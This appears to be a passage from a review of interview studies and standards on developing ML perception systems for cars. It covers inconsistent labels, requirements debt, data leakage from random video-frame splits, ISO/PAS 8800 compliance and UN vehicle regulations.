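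The interviewees could often work out from a function how accurate its detector had to be, but they could not work out how precise the labels had to be, because that depends on how the training software responds to imprecise labels. Each team therefore translates the requirement for the next one, and one interviewee warned that things easily get lost on the way. Safety First, AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 all require this step, in which a team derives its data requirements from its safety requirements.

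Some teams start with rough requirements, test the car in many scenarios and learn from the results how they want it to behave. One engineer said the team would certainly not begin with the V-model, because requirements cannot capture everything an autonomous vehicle does. Another thought the conventional parts of the system could still follow the classical process.

The interviewees also lacked a measure of variety. One asked how a team could know that it had covered "not only enough children, but also enough variety of children". The number of images doesn't measure this. A detector would probably learn less about children from 10,000 images of 20 children than from 2,000 images of 2,000 children. SMIRK is an extreme case, with 67,534 verification images of a single boy.

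The engineers worried less about bounding boxes that were a few pixels off than about inconsistent labels. Hundreds of people label the images and interpret the instructions differently, so the same kind of object can get different classes in different images. A car changing lanes is a typical difficult case, because the instructions may not specify which lane to assign it to. Some labellers also work under time limits.

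Inconsistent labels can mislead a team about why a detector scores poorly. If half of the labellers mark people pushing bicycles as pedestrians and the other half mark them as cyclists, a detector that always labels them as pedestrians will match only about half of the test labels for such people. The team might spend months collecting more images of them, although the labelling instructions caused the problem.

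The workshop participants voted inconsistency the most pressing labelling problem, but the vote is weak evidence because inconsistency received five of the 31 votes (16%) and three other problems received four each. The interviews are a better reason to take inconsistency seriously. A more recent case study across several organisations, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), sorted labelling errors by type, cause and effect, and asked practitioners whether they found the classification useful.

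The lack of quality measures also makes contracts difficult. One engineer at a vision-systems developer said customers usually demand that the system never miss a pedestrian and leave the developer to turn this into something feasible. Another interviewee had received precise labelling requirements along with images that nobody could label that precisely. Carmakers press their suppliers for better quality measures, but the suppliers find these just as hard to define.

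One team chose suppliers it could talk to over the cheapest or most accurate ones because it wanted to change requirements during the project without reopening the commercial negotiation each time. Heyn and colleagues see a general shift from purchasing to partnership, partly because the two sides often discover the real limits of the operational design domain (ODD) only while they develop the system. Such late discovery is a problem for any lifecycle in which the customer writes the requirements once and the supplier then works through the stages.

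Wu (2024), in *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software*, reached a more favourable view of the V-model from interviews with 11 people at nine software companies, none of them carmakers. Wu concludes that following the V-model takes extra effort but fits the problems that arise when software developers and ML scientists work together, such as unclear responsibility for testing the whole system. The study's design may have encouraged agreement, because Wu found the participants through personal contacts and went through a list of known problems in each interview before turning to how the V-model might help.

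The two results are compatible. The V-model gives each level of a product an owner and a test, which helps when several teams share the work, but it doesn't help them decide what a dataset must contain, which is where the Swedish engineers got stuck.

### Documents that fall behind the model

For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, a study of what happens to requirements after a team has written them, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025. Requirements debt consists of incomplete, contradictory or outdated requirements that a project will have to repair later.

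The main mechanism is that the model changes faster than its documentation. Suppose a detector at first only locates pedestrians, and a later version also predicts where they will walk. The planning software begins to use the predictions, but nobody writes down how accurate they must be or how far ahead they must extend. The tests still cover only location, so the new version passes without anyone checking the predictions the car now depends on.

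Other changes accumulate in the same way. When a carmaker fits a better camera, the team has to recalibrate the software that combines the sensor data, and if it postpones this, the documents no longer match the car. One interviewee reported that countries were beginning to adapt the safety-rating tests of Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, to their own needs, so a company may need several versions of the same requirement. The same system also gets different scores when the method of risk analysis changes.

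The explanation is plausible, but the published quotations support some parts of it better than others. For example, Saeeda and Abraham infer a backlog of unfinished checks partly from a remark that new software can make the same hardware behave differently, which shows that behaviour changes but not that checks are left unfinished. They report that participants described postponed checks and gaps in documentation, but they did not measure either, for instance by comparing a company's requirements with its current model. They also count 13 companies in their sample, but their list of interviewees names Volvo and Zenseact twice each, so the real number is probably 11 or 12.

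### Data leakage at one carmaker

Data leakage, an overlap between training and evaluation data that inflates the model's score, is one of the few problems in this area with a fairly clear test. In *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people from two teams at one carmaker. One team works on cabin-facing cameras and the other on outward-facing sensors. Three of the five researchers work for Volvo Cars.

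All six people who prepared data or trained models had encountered data leakage, at work or in academic projects. Most blamed how the data had been split. One engineer described pooling images from several vehicles, then randomly assigning 70% to training and 30% to validation.

Randomly splitting individual frames between training and evaluation sets fails for video. Suppose a recording consists of scenes with 50 similar frames each, and 70% of frames go to training. The chance that all 50 frames of a scene land in the training set is 0.7⁵⁰, or about 2 in 100 million, so practically every scene appears in both sets. Assigning whole scenes, or whole places, to one set or the other solves this problem.

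Splitting data by place can miss overlaps. One interviewee reported recordings of the same location that looked different because they were driven in opposite directions. Teams look for such overlaps by grouping images by GPS position and by using a pretrained network to find similar images. They are also suspicious of results that seem too good, especially for a condition on which they have little data.

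The engineers said they had found the industrial cases during feasibility studies or pilots, well before release. This is only partly reassuring, because the interviews could not reveal leaks that nobody had noticed. The design and verification engineers reported no cases from their own daily work. Either the data teams had removed every leak before it reached these engineers, or some leaks got through and were mistaken for good results.

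Preventing data leakage depended more on experience than on formal policy. ML engineers thought about how to split the data, while designers and verification engineers thought about whether the scenarios were representative. One system designer did not consider leakage because it was not part of the job. Yet designers write the requirements that others follow when collecting data, so a rule such as "no street in both sets" would fit in their documents.

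Babu and colleagues recommend a fixed evaluation set and automatic similarity checks whenever a team adds data. Both would suit a company that retrains often, because each new batch of images could introduce a leak.

### What companies do with ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's independence requirement for datasets addresses this problem directly, but it helps only if companies use the document. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld asked about this in *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (June 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology written with IBM. CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) is the practice of building, testing and releasing software changes automatically and often. The researchers interviewed 12 people, drew up guidance from what they learned, and asked six others to assess it.

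Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their companies largely had no formal framework for following it. Interviewees noted that the document is voluntary and that its requirements are new enough that they will probably change, so companies that work on conformity early may have to repeat that work. One participant described a chicken-and-egg problem, in which the standard depends on the technology settling while the technology needs a standard.

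The interviewees' comments on compliance mostly concern ISO 26262. They typically had general knowledge of ISO/PAS 8800 but no practical experience with it, and the interviewers gave them a short introduction. The study is therefore good evidence that few companies had a framework for ISO/PAS 8800, but weaker evidence about the effects of adopting one.

Frequent retraining would probably make the problems with ISO 26262 worse. An industry researcher said in an interview that nobody could really put together a safety case for thousands of updates, and that auditors usually accepted evidence that the company was doing some of the work. The researcher also said that companies claimed to comply without doing everything the standard requires. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld also cite a report that updating a safety case for a single bug fix can take two weeks or more. At that rate one team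 could document at most 26 fixes a year, and a retrained model usually needs more new evidence than a bug fix.

Their advice includes offering fewer variants of a vehicle, so that each combination of hardware and software can be tested more thoroughly, and including fixed conformity checks in each short development cycle. They also judged which parts of ISO/PAS 8800 matter most at each stage of work. Planning scored highest with 12 points, but data collection, modelling and testing each scored 11. Because the scale depends on judgement, a one-point difference is too small to guide where a company should focus its effort.

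The six assessors thought AI tools could take over much of the paperwork. They accepted the most automation for managing data and for testing a system against its requirements, and the least for writing the safety requirements. All six rejected development without human involvement, mainly because a person or a company has to be accountable when something fails. That reason will remain as the tools improve, but one assessor's objection that an AI-written hazard analysis could read well and still be "bogus" may fade. The guidance has not been tried in a real development project.

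### How much the interviews can carry

| Study | People | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Heyn and colleagues; Habibullah and colleagues | 19, in seven group interviews, plus a workshop | Five companies in the Swedish car industry |
| Wu | 11 | Nine software companies outside the car industry |
| Saeeda and Abraham | 16 | Mainly the Swedish car industry, with three researchers |
| Babu and colleagues | 10 | One carmaker |
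| Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld | 12, then 6 | Eight of the 12 and three of the six worked in Sweden |

Excluding Wu, the studies cover at most 63 people. The four research groups all have links to the same two universities in Gothenburg, and the companies overlap. For example, employees of Zenseact and Kognic co-wrote the 2023 papers, and others from both companies took part in the 2025 interviews. Agreement among the studies may therefore partly come from the same community repeating its own views.

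Still, interviews are a reasonable way to find out where a process causes trouble, and Grundstein and colleagues encountered the same lack of data criteria in Germany. Interviews cannot show how often a problem occurs or how much a remedy helps. Sweden also has a mature car-safety culture, as the Chalmers students point out, so companies elsewhere could be further behind. They may also have solved problems that the Swedish engineers had not.

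### What certificates and regulators check

LHP, an engineering company that sells services in this field, reports that carmakers are asking suppliers of perception and driver-monitoring parts for the 2026 and 2027 model years to attest that their process aligns with ISO/PAS 8800. It compares this with how a good Automotive SPICE rating became an entry condition about ten years ago. It also reports that some national approval authorities have begun asking for evidence in the form that ISO/PAS 8800 suggests.

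LHP has a commercial interest in this trend, and the Chalmers interviews suggest that many companies did not yet have an established framework to back up such a statement. Both accounts may be right if customers are asking for something their suppliers are only beginning to set up.

An attestation of this kind describes how a supplier works. It cannot by itself establish that a detector is fit for an ASIL D function, because ISO/PAS 8800 sets no pass marks and, as CARIAD pointed out, provides no route to an ASIL. An attestation to the 2024 edition also will not automatically carry over to the full standard that ISO is preparing.

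A carmaker should ask which teams and products an attestation covers, and whether the auditor looked at any real datasets. An auditor who hasn't looked at any could approve a written rule against data leakage at a company whose engineers still split their video frames at random.

Regulators also assess the development process, and their assessments carry more force because a car that fails cannot go on sale. UN Regulation No. 157 has applied since 2021 to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver watching the road. It requires the manufacturer to show the approval authority a safety management system that covers the product from design to retirement. The manufacturer must document how it manages requirements, testing, faults and releases, carry out regular independent internal audits, monitor safety-relevant incidents on the road and report critical ones. The UN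 forum responsible for vehicle rules has since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, centred on a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management and reporting after release.

Regulation No. 157 sets no rules for training data. A company could meet the regulation's process requirements with the V-model, the W-model or its own method, as long as the authority accepts the result. This allows for better approaches, but the authority has to judge datasets without an agreed measure of when they are good enough.

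UN Regulation No. 156 is more directly relevant to retraining. It requires a manufacturer to operate a certified management system for software updates, and the certificate lasts at most three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects any approved system. If it does, the authority may have to approve the change before the cars receive it. This is difficult for a retrained detector because the manufacturer cannot tell from the change itself which behaviour it affects. Neither regulation applies in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

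### The missing comparison

None of these projects, interviews or reviews compares a product developed under a given lifecycle with a similar product developed without it. The closest work tests single steps of a lifecycle.

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a stop-sign recogniser on a public set of German traffic signs and a model that finds railway tracks on a public set of railway images. They then used several measures of data quality to find gaps in the test data, such as missing combinations of weather and light, and added images to fill them. Both models scored worse on the enlarged test sets. Sahu and Carlan conclude that the new images exposed weaknesses that the original images did not.

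Finding a model's weaknesses is useful because a team can only repair those it knows about. But the method keeps new images partly because the model does badly on them, so a lower score is almost guaranteed. A stronger test would check whether the weaknesses also appear on the road, or whether repairing them produces a better detector than collecting more images at random.

*The ML FMEA in Action* (2026) adds experience with Torc's method, drawing on work in cars, aerospace, industrial robots and defence. It introduces new rating criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the traditional ones had proved ambiguous for machine learning. This addresses one of the obvious objections to Torc's first version. Like the other reports from practice, it describes how people used a method but does not measure what would have happened without it.

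A proper comparison of lifecycles would be expensive because its sample size is the number of teams, not the number of pedestrians in the test data. Suppose that a better process lowers the share of missed pedestrians from 5% to 4%, and that teams using the same process typically differ by about one percentage point. A study would need about 17 teams for each process to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Testing only two teams, one for each process, on a million images each would measure the difference between them very precisely, but could not show whether the process had caused it.

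A cheaper experiment could test whether a lifecycle catches mistakes. Researchers could give several teams the same dataset with planted errors, such as copied labels, scenes that appear in both training and test data, and no examples of wheelchair users. Half of the teams would follow one of the lifecycles and half would work as usual, and the researchers would count the errors each team found and the hours it spent. The result would cover only the kinds of mistake the researchers had thought of. To choose the errors, they could start with the lists from Radlak and colleagues, Torc and the leakage study.
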